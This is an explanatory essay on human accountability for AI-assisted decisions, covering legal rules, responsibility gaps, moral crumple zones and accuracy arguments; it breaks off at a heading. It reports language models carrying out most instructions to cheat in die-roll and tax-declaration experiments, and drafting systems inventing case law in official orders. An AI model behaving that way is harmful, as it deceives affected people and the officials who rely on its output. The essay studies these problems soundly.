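# Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions, and how the law requires it

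## What the principle says

Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions is the principle that a person who decides with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) still answers for the decision. A decision is AI-assisted if a person makes it after receiving a score, recommendation, summary or draft from an AI system. Since the 1970s, legislatures, courts and agencies have tried to turn the principle into enforceable rules for judges, tax officers, employers, lenders and benefits offices. Their rules differ widely, partly because the principle combines two separate claims and partly because people use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" loosely.

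Suppose a tax officer has to decide whether to penalise a trader for a false declaration. An AI system drafts the order, with reasons and supporting case law. The officer checks the sum, skims the reasons and signs. One of the judgments cited in the order does not exist, because the system generated a plausible name and citation for it. Indian courts have dealt with real orders of this kind. Thyagarajan reports in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* that a state tax officer admitted drafting one with AI. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (2026), an order by Justice Datta, the Supreme Court of India set aside another, a customs penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees.

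### Responsibility, accountability and liability

A person is responsible for an outcome when their relation to it makes praise, blame or a duty to repair fitting. Philosophers dispute the details, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: the person had some control over the outcome, could know and weigh the likely consequences, and was free to act otherwise. The tax officer seems to meet them all. Her signature gave the order its force, a few minutes in a case-law database would have exposed the invented judgment, and nobody made her sign. Her responsibility would be less certain if her office allowed four minutes for each file and gave her no database. She would still cause the penalty by signing, but she would have much less opportunity to know that the order was bad, and less freedom to hold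 it back.

People also say that the software was "responsible" for the invented judgment, and they are right in the sense that it caused the error. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished this causal responsibility from the responsibility that goes with a role, from liability, and from the capacities a person needs before anyone can fairly blame them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his scheme underlies many discussions of computing. In this case, the role of penalising traders belongs to the officer.

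Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government that treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must inform the forum about his or her conduct, and the forum can ask questions and may then pass judgement. Bovens requires that consequences be at least possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Publishing an order, or attaching a notice that AI drafted it, is therefore not enough for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine anyone's conduct.

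A recent case from southern India is an example. James (2026), in *Telangana High Court Summons Jangaon Collector For Passing Revenue Order*, reported on 5 December that the court had summoned a district collector, a senior administrative official, after repeatedly noticing orders that appeared to be written by AI. The summons does not mean that the collector is to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper on the people who direct AI agents, likewise says that the responsible person first owes an answer and is exposed to blame only if that answer fails. An official may well have a good answer, for instance that she checked every citation against an official database and the database was wrong.

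Liability is a legal obligation to pay, repair or suffer a penalty for a wrong, and a person can be fully accountable without being liable. Section 155 of India's Customs Act, 1962 bars suits and prosecutions against officers for what they do in good faith under the Act. A customs officer who signed an order like the one in the example might therefore have to defend it in court and see it annulled, but owe the trader nothing. It is harder to say whether someone who signs a text without reading it acts in good faith. In the Gadiya case, the judges sent the matter to a different officer of the same rank and left any action against the officer who issued the order to the appointing authority. Liability can also arise without personal blame, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

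The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work from the 1990s the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, saw a practical danger in confusing liability with accountability. The search for a liable person tends to stop once there is somebody to pay, and nobody else has to answer for the outcome. Accountability in her sense extends to everyone who had a part in the outcome, which in the tax case would include the manager who bought the system and the company that built it. The consultant Guy Pearce disagrees, arguing in Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability", because an entire organisation cannot go to jail. But his reason concerns punishment, which somebody does have to allocate, and it doesn't prevent any number of people from owing an explanation.

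### Two claims in one principle

When people say that humans must stay accountable for AI-assisted decisions, they may mean that using a tool does not relieve a person of responsibility (the responsibility claim), or that a human must make the decision or at least review it (the human-decision claim). The responsibility claim is about who answers for a decision afterwards, however it was made. The human-decision claim is a procedural rule that applies before anything has gone wrong.

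The High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh stated the responsibility claim plainly when it held that the judge who wrote a judicial order is solely responsible for its correctness (Verma, 2026, *HC cautions Judicial Officers against blind reliance on AI, unverified citations*). The Supreme Court of India came close to the human-decision claim in the Gadiya order, where Datta accepted AI as an aid to speed but added that "assistance can never be substituted for adjudication".

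Article 14 of Italy's 2025 law on AI, as printed in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, the state's official journal, contains both claims in one sentence. Public bodies use AI to support their decisions and must respect the decision-making power of the person in charge, who remains "l'unica responsabile", the only one responsible, for the resulting measures. Bovens points out that French, German, Spanish and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from responsibility. The Italian *responsabile* is similarly broad, so the sentence alone does not show whether the official must explain the measure, bear the consequences, or both.

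Each claim can hold without the other. Section 2 of the United Kingdom's *Social Security Act 1998* allows either an officer or a computer to make a decision on benefits, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. No human has to look at the individual case. The barristers' magazine *Counsel* interprets the section as presuming human responsibility for the machines, and notes that Parliament passed it long before large language models came into mainstream use. The wording is arguably narrower than the responsibility claim, because an officer could be responsible for running a computer properly but not for the merits of every decision it issues.

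A legislature could also do the reverse, requiring an official to review every AI recommendation to refuse a benefit while making the company that built the system pay for its errors. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights leans towards moving responsibility in that direction. It concluded that developers, who make AI systems, have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who use the systems to make decisions about people. In its view, those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it.

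A person may also take part in a decision without enough control over it to justify blame. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) separates authority to approve an action from accountability for it: a person may have authority but little information, or may have to answer for a process whose design they cannot change. This is why much of the law calls for "meaningful" human review, which means review by a person with the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. A reviewer who lacks these is likely to rubber-stamp the proposed decision, that is, approve it without examining it.

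An objection to one of these claims may not count against another. Evidence that reviewers miss the machine's errors counts against the human-decision claim, or at least against careless versions of it, but the tax officer may still be accountable for what she signs. Even if it is unfair to blame her under a four-minute quota, that is no reason to let the system issue penalties alone.

### The 1979 slide and the history of the idea

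The best-known statement of the principle combines the two claims. It appears on a page reputedly from a 1979 internal IBM training course, and Willison (2025) reproduces the page in *A computer can never be held accountable*. The post's title is the page's premise, and the conclusion is that a computer "must never make a management decision".

The sentence's date and origin rest on one person's account, which may be true. Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, believes that the image first appeared online in February 2017, in a Twitter post by @bumblebike, who gave the 1979 origin and later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An archivist at IBM searched the corporate collection several times and could not find the document, although branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud's article on IBM's website prints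 the sentence with the credit "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and no further reference. Since IBM's archivist could not find the manual, that credit adds little independent confirmation.

The slide's conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. Under the British Act of 1998, by contrast, the computer decides and an officer is responsible. The slide's premise, that a computer can't be held accountable, is also disputed. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, argue that a program can be morally accountable if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive enough, since people can modify or delete it when it behaves badly. Deletion is a kind of consequence, but accountability as Bovens defines it also includes an obligation to justify one's conduct, and it is doubtful that a program can have such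 an obligation. Deborah Johnson objects that treating the program as a moral agent draws attention away from the people who built and deployed it. Treating it this way also leaves open who should make amends.

The idea is older than the slide. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping and to William I of England, who in 1085 required property holders to give a count of their possessions. Now officials account to citizens instead. France restricted machine-made decisions by statute in 1978. In the 1990s Nissenbaum named blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the number of people behind any system, the acceptance of software bugs as inevitable, and software companies' habit of claiming ownership while disclaiming liability. She was writing about programs that malfunctioned, but a drafting system that invents a judgment may show no sign of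 malfunction, and its output looks like any other order on the officer's desk.

### From drafting to deciding

The principle covers consequential decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a sentence, a tax demand, a dismissal or a refusal of benefits. Lawmakers can define these decisions by their effects or by a list of subjects. California's regulators chose a list. According to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, they define a "significant decision" as one that provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The list omits tax penalties, as one would expect of rules for businesses that deal with consumers.

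How serious a decision looks also depends on whose losses one counts. In Bonderud's article, Pearce puts AI lending at the low-stakes end because, at worst, a borrower defaults and the lender goes to court. That reasoning leaves out applicants the system wrongly rejects, and California includes lending on its list.

AI's part in such a decision can range from small to large. It may only draft, by writing up a conclusion the officer has already reached or summarising the file. It may recommend, for example by scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending or proposing the amount of a penalty. Or it may decide, which makes the decision solely automated, meaning that no person is meaningfully involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides the range more finely, into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and applies a different test to each. A prediction must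 be accurate and fair. A recommendation must have proper grounds, which it lacks if the document behind it does not support it. The test for a decision is whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised judgement or acted by reflex, and whether they could in fact have overridden it. The test for execution is whether there was authority for the act and whether anyone can undo it.

Under this scheme, the tax order has two faults, for which different people may have to answer: the draft relied on a ruling that does not exist, and the officer adopted it without checking. The same work cites *SCHUFA*, a European case on credit scoring in which the score itself counted as the decision because the lender simply adopted it. It concludes that when people adopt a recommendation without exercising judgement, whoever answers for the recommendation also answers for the decision. This makes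 another person accountable but does not necessarily release the officer.

Laws differ in how much a technology must contribute to a decision before they apply. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that people use to "materially influence" a consequential decision, including output that merely guides or assists, though PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* lists exclusions for tools that solely summarise, translate or draft. The California Privacy Protection Agency sets a higher threshold, covering only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An exclusion for drafting is hard to apply. The tax officer considered her system a drafting tool, but it also chose the legal authorities for the penalty, and a program that does that has started to make recommendations.

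Lawmakers and courts have used six main techniques to give the principle legal force. A ban forbids solely automated decisions of a given kind. Review on request lets a machine decide first and gives the affected person a right to human review afterwards. In Colorado, people may ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration after an adverse outcome, according to the General Assembly's official summary of the state's act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Oversight duties require developers or deployers to arrange for people to monitor an AI system and to disregard, correct or stop it. Some laws reserve a decision to a named official. Under article 15 of the Italian law in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, only magistrates may interpret the law, weigh facts and evidence, and adopt judicial measures. An attribution rule treats a computer's output as the act of a named official or body, so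 that the citizen has somebody to appeal against even if no human saw the case. Such a rule is most useful where legislation allows computers to decide, as in Britain or in Australia, where Services Australia lists a section under which the Secretary may arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Sign-off rules make an order valid only once a particular person has signed it, which identifies who must answer for it but does not ensure that the signatory has read it.

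## Whether responsibility stays with the person who uses the tool

The responsibility claim, that using a tool does not relieve a person of responsibility, follows from three premises:

1. Somebody entitled to do so gave the power to decide to a person.
2. The tool cannot give reasons on its own account or bear a sanction.
3. A person who is free to reject an output adopts it by acting on it.

If all three premises hold, that person answers for the result. The tax officer who signed an order citing an invented judgment seems to meet them. The law gave her the power to penalise the trader, nobody can summon or discipline her drafting system, and she could have removed the citation. But each premise has exceptions, and most of the philosophical dispute is about how free such a person really is.

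### The power to decide and the tool's inability to answer

Statutes give judges and tax officers the power to decide, but the Act of 1998 lets a computer make British benefits decisions. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias describes an informal rule for machines in general. An operator who runs a machine as the manufacturer specified accepts responsibility for what it does, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the candle's maker is to blame if it explodes.

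The rule works for candles because everyone knows what a candle does, but no manual can list what a language model will write. If the supplier warns only that drafts may contain errors, the officer knows that she must check them, but not which sentences are wrong.

A language model will produce reasons for almost any order if asked, but it faces no consequences if they are false. Some philosophers, however, take the idea of punishing machines seriously. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* starts from the worry that there may be no appropriate person to punish when a sophisticated AI causes harm and, as its title suggests, considers punishing the robot itself.

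The tax officer would be responsible for her decision even if the drafting system could answer for its work. A judge who signs a clerk's draft answers for the judgment, even though the clerk can explain the draft and lose his job over it. If a drafting system could do the same, the trader could question both the system and the officer. So much falls on her now because the tool can't.

### Responsibility gaps

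The premise about adopting an output assumes that the person was free to reject it, which requires more than a reject button. Matthias argues that with machines that learn, sometimes nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility, which are control, knowledge and freedom to act otherwise. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns which ground is hard to cross by storing pictures of the terrain it has covered, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the route depended on pictures the vehicle took after landing. Matthias calls cases like this, where nobody has enough control to deserve blame, a responsibility gap.

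Matthias rejects human review as a remedy in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. Its designers meant it for places without a senior pathologist. If every machine could have an expert to check it, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". He adds that supervision is impossible where the machine has better information than its operator, or acts too fast, like the software that controls sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower.

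That is too strong for many AI-assisted decisions, because checking a result can take far less work than producing it. The officer might need a day to write the order herself but only a few minutes to look up the judgments cited in it. A judge can't look up whether a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending is right, and the best she can do is form her own estimate and compare the two. Matthias's worry therefore applies more strongly to predictions than to drafts.

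In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that such gaps make it unethical to use autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. He thinks neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine can fairly be blamed, yet the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons. He accepts that requiring a human operator to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects battle to become too fast for the operator to keep that role. An AI-assisted decision still has a human operator, so his argument counts against the tax officer's responsibility only to the extent that her approval becomes a formality.

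A later article in the same journal, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption. There is at least a tension between his claim that autonomy and moral responsibility "go hand in hand" and his description of a machine autonomous enough to relieve its commander of blame but not autonomous enough to bear the blame itself. He places such machines in a grey area between tools and full moral agents, and the dispute is over whether that area exists.

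Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. There would then be someone to explain and make amends, but it is less clear that blaming the volunteer would be fair, since accepting responsibility gives them no more control over the machine.

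Other philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are common, or that they are always bad. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), argues that those who worry about them have not made clear when gaps occur or why they matter. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that some gaps are welcome because handing a choice to a machine may spare people a heavy moral burden when every option is tragic.

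One of Matthias's examples supports the view that a responsibility gap can be harmless. If a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio from Earth, with a delay of twenty minutes, loses it in a sandstorm, society blames nobody and shares the cost through taxes or insurance. A trader ordered to pay a penalty over a customs declaration is worse off, because such a dispute is rarely a tragic choice and the trader needs someone to explain the order and correct it. An official can do both without being to blame for the order. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) accordingly distinguish gaps in culpability from gaps in accountability, and an office can have the first without the second.

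### Many hands and the nearest human

In an ordinary office, many people may each have had a little control over a decision. Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many programmers and executives helped make it that the responsibility of the key individuals was hard to see. Several people were likewise involved in the tax order.

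Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error.

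Elish's second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and the plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Under American rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Similarly, a supplier who sells a drafting system on condition that a person reviews each draft makes any missed error the reviewer's fault.

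Elish writes about perceptions of blame, mainly in the American press, and not about legal liability. In a counterexample she gives, the technicians who operated the Therac-25 largely escaped blame because they could not see the malfunction and because investigators had months to find the software error before the accidents became widely known. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter over the crash of Flight 447, which Elish also discusses, and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The judges reversed a 2023 acquittal and fined each company the maximum, €225,000. Both companies said they would appeal. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court pointed to known risks, including sensor icing and inadequate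 pilot training. A court can therefore move blame away from the operator, though in this case it took nearly seventeen years.

Matthias has also come to look beyond the operator. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### Tracking and tracing

If the nearest person may be the wrong one to blame, there has to be some other way of finding the right one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed one for weapons and meant it to apply more widely. They build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count machines as part of that process. They then set two conditions, both of them necessary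 for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking.** The decision-making system must respond, in a way that people can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. This holds however many layers of software or devices separate a person from the final effects.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to a proper moral understanding in at least one person who helped design it or who uses it. That person must (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world, and (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of those effects and her role.

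A system tracks the facts if its output would have changed had the facts been different. The paper's example is an image classifier that correctly tells wolves from huskies until someone shows it a husky in the snow. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it had learned to recognise the snow. The tax order fails the same test, since the drafting system would have cited the invented judgment whether or not a court had delivered it. But the people who operate a system count as part of it for this test. An officer who looks up each citation restores tracking, because she would strike out a judgment she could not find. If she signs without reading, nothing in the process would respond to the judgment's absence.

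Tracing can fail even when everybody means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. No single person has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap. The same could happen in a tax office. The supplier might know that its model invents citations and expect officers to check them, while the officers know that they will answer for their orders but believe that the model copies its citations from a database. An afternoon's training might close that gap.

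Tracing can also make a person responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is likewise responsible for the result. Van den Hoven applies the idea to a pilot who is "locked in" to a collision-avoidance system that won't let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked the system beforehand and failed to, his later helplessness is no excuse. If he did check, but engineers or inspectors had let him down, they are responsible. Designers must not make such checks unduly difficult.

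This is a good answer to much of what Matthias says. The officer is responsible for relying on a system that invents judgments if she knew, or could easily have learned, that it does so, even if she did not foresee the particular judgment it invented. However, this assumes that she chose to rely on the system. If the office installed it and told her to use it, her superiors made that choice and bear much of the responsibility for it.

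### Three tax officers

In the first scenario, an officer has an hour for each file and access to a case-law database, but she signs without looking anything up. All three premises hold. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even against other evidence, may explain her lapse and perhaps make it more forgivable, but she knew what she was relying on and could have found the error in minutes. The supplier may share responsibility for the invented judgment without reducing hers.

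If the officer has only ten seconds for each file, she signs 360 orders an hour. Her screen still has a "reject" button, and nobody would punish her for using it, but she has no way to find out which orders deserve rejection, and rejecting them at random would help no one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a philosophical case in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. Frances Kamm holds that the captain, who set up the choice, is responsible for the threat, and that Jim is not. The manager who set the officer's quota is in a similar position to the captain.

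The officer is still partly responsible. After a week she knows she is signing orders she has not examined, and she can tell her superiors so or decline to certify that she has examined them. She is much more responsible for keeping quiet, and for signing any certificate she knows is false, than for a judgment the system invented in one of the day's 2,880 files.

The last officer has all the time she needs, but her office forbids her to depart from the system's output. The premise about adoption is false here, because she is not free to reject anything. Whoever issued the instruction decided in advance to accept every order the system would produce, and answers for those orders much as the coin-tosser does. Her signature only records that decision. She remains responsible for what she can still do, such as reporting an obvious error or, in an extreme case, refusing to sign. An office can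 get nearly the same result without a prohibition by requiring a written justification for every departure and none for agreement. Her freedom then depends on how hard it is for her to depart from the output.

### How people behave when they delegate

A person can be responsible without feeling responsible, and delegation may weaken the feeling. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on this. The researchers hypothesised that people avoid cheating partly because they dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a machine eases this discomfort if its user can get it to cheat without spelling out how.

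In the first study, 597 American participants saw ten die rolls and earned as many cents as the number reported for each, so they could earn more by reporting dishonestly. One group reported the rolls themselves, and three other groups each had a different way of instructing a simple program to report for them. One of these groups wrote rules stating which number the program should report for each roll. Another trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, honest or dishonest. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

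| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures. The dial result seems partly due to the scoring, because only one of the seven positions counted as honest. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the reported numbers instead of the categories.

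The effect seems to depend more on how people give instructions than on whether they instruct a machine. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. In about a quarter of the instructions, people asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more from the model than from the human.

The tax experiment repeated this design with a more realistic task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wrote instructions for human and machine agents, who made the declaration for them. On average, they intended human agents to declare 85.0% of the income and machines 82.9%, a small but statistically reliable difference. The researchers note that two percentage points of compliance could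 matter a great deal to a tax authority.

The agents themselves differed much more. Across the die and tax tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. An explicit prohibition at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than any other safeguard the researchers tried. Newer systems have since replaced the models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the percentages may no longer hold. The human figures are relevant to the officer who is not allowed to depart from the output, because even a person without discretion might refuse to take part in something plainly dishonest, though refusing is easier when it means losing a few cents than when it means losing a job.

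None of this measures felt responsibility directly. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers, so a weaker sense of responsibility is an inference from what people did. Delegation also does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that it made people behave better in a task where members of a group must contribute to avoid a shared loss. Participants in the tax experiment were declaring their own income for gain, whereas a tax officer who signs a bad order is usually careless, and someone else bears the loss.

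The experiments also leave open who is responsible. Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" has asked for false reports, even if it doesn't feel like lying. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are not entirely consistent on this point. Their tracing condition requires only that a person be in a position to understand that others may blame her for the outcome, but when they discuss military commanders, they suggest that control may be missing if the commanders do not perceive the machine's actions as their own. On the second reading, an interface that weakened people's sense of responsibility would also relieve them of that responsibility, and a supplier could sell such an interface. The tracing condition is the better guide because under it, a person who could easily have understood her part in the outcome must still answer for it.

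## Whether to require a human when the machine is more accurate

Even if the tax officer answers for every order she signs, she should not necessarily be the one deciding. Suppose a benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year. Its officials get 8,000 wrong, and a computer system would get 3,000 wrong. A law requiring an official to decide every claim would then cause 5,000 more wrong decisions a year and make claimants wait longer. Letting officials see the system's answer and overrule it may not help much, because they may overrule it when it is right.

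Flint, Michigan, made a similar trade in 2018. Under community pressure, the city stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the law professor Aziz Huq, describes the case.

Delay can matter as much as error. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan to cut the time for each unemployment benefits ruling from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends a result, and a human referee signs the ruling or revises it. A referee who now finishes two or three rulings in an eight-hour day could finish 96. But if the five minutes include the referee's own reading, the referee would still sign each ruling while contributing little of the judgement behind it.

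### Evidence from bail and diagnosis

Bail was an early test of the accuracy objection. American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release a defendant before trial, and the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to make that prediction from past cases. In their simulations, using the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to about two-fifths without increasing crime. They also trained a model to predict the judges' choices, and concluded that a key problem was that judges tended to treat "noise" as signal. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, later said that judges were releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk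 ones.

Judges and algorithms are hard to compare on accuracy. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out that the data come from earlier judges' decisions, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a man because he threatened a witness in the corridor. An algorithm that saw only his file might have released him, and no record would show whether that was a mistake. The researchers used differences between strict and lenient judges to correct for these missing outcomes, but they could not observe them.

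Medical diagnosis is easier to check because doctors often learn the right answer eventually. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. The system uses a simulated panel of clinicians to decide what to ask a patient and which tests to order (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*). *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

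These were simulations, and an earlier paper on the same benchmark, Nori, Daswani and colleagues' *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how they worked. The doctor or AI system read two or three sentences about a patient, then questioned a language model that had the case file and disclosed findings only on request. If they ordered a test that the real patient never had, the model made up a plausible result. Physicians who checked 508 of its answers objected to only eight, so the method seems sound in this respect. But the journal selects its cases for difficulty and teaching value, and none of the patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who had none. The physicians in that paper were also generalists working alone, who in practice might have referred such patients to a specialist.

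The 2026 comparison removed one handicap for some physicians by letting them look things up. This raised their score by 14 points, but they still scored 47 points below the AI. EconoTimes notes that the study did not test specialist teams or establish what happens to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

The gap was smaller in a separate study of emergency room diagnosis. An OpenAI model working from patients' histories was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The researchers stressed to Michigan Public that the model had only text, whereas doctors must also attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). However, when researchers at Mass General Brigham,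 a Boston hospital group, took language models through 29 published cases in stages, the models were good at the final diagnosis but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should still be considering.

These results make it risky to defend human decisions by arguing that humans make fewer mistakes, though they don't show that a system will judge benefit claims better than an official does. The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expected this before any of the diagnostic studies appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they looked for a defence of human judgement that would still hold once machines performed better.

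### The case against a right to a human decision

Huq's article is the fullest argument against a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible justifications and concludes that none is sufficient: accuracy across the whole population, the affected person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machine decisions are poorly reasoned or not individualized enough, and harm to third parties. He also thinks human and machine decisions differ less than they seem to, since people design the system and choose its data, and he therefore sees a demand for a human decision as a demand about when a human takes part.

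In its place, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it scores at 20% risk go on to do the thing predicted. Huq's right is broader and would also deal with discrimination, privacy and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses the general idea of a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

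Calibration describes a system's performance over many people, but a person with a complaint usually has only one case. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. A low error rate would not have helped her, because it doesn't show which decisions are wrong. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems. This right is compatible with Huq's, and it lets the machine decide first.

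Huq thinks machine decisions are feasible only where the volume is high and there is enough historical data for good predictions. That includes welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing, but excludes many matters that courts now settle by trial.

Eugene Volokh goes further in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), arguing that if software can regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions and is secure against hacking, people should in principle accept it as a judge, even though no human judgement lies behind its opinions. His test has the merit of holding software and human judges to the same standard, but persuasiveness is probably the wrong standard. An order that relies on an invented judgment may persuade a reader who doesn't look the judgment up, so the competition's referees would have to check the law and the record as well as the prose. Winning the competition also wouldn't settle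 who must answer for an opinion that turns out to be wrong.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute a premise of many arguments for automating decisions, that humans decide so badly that a machine would be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

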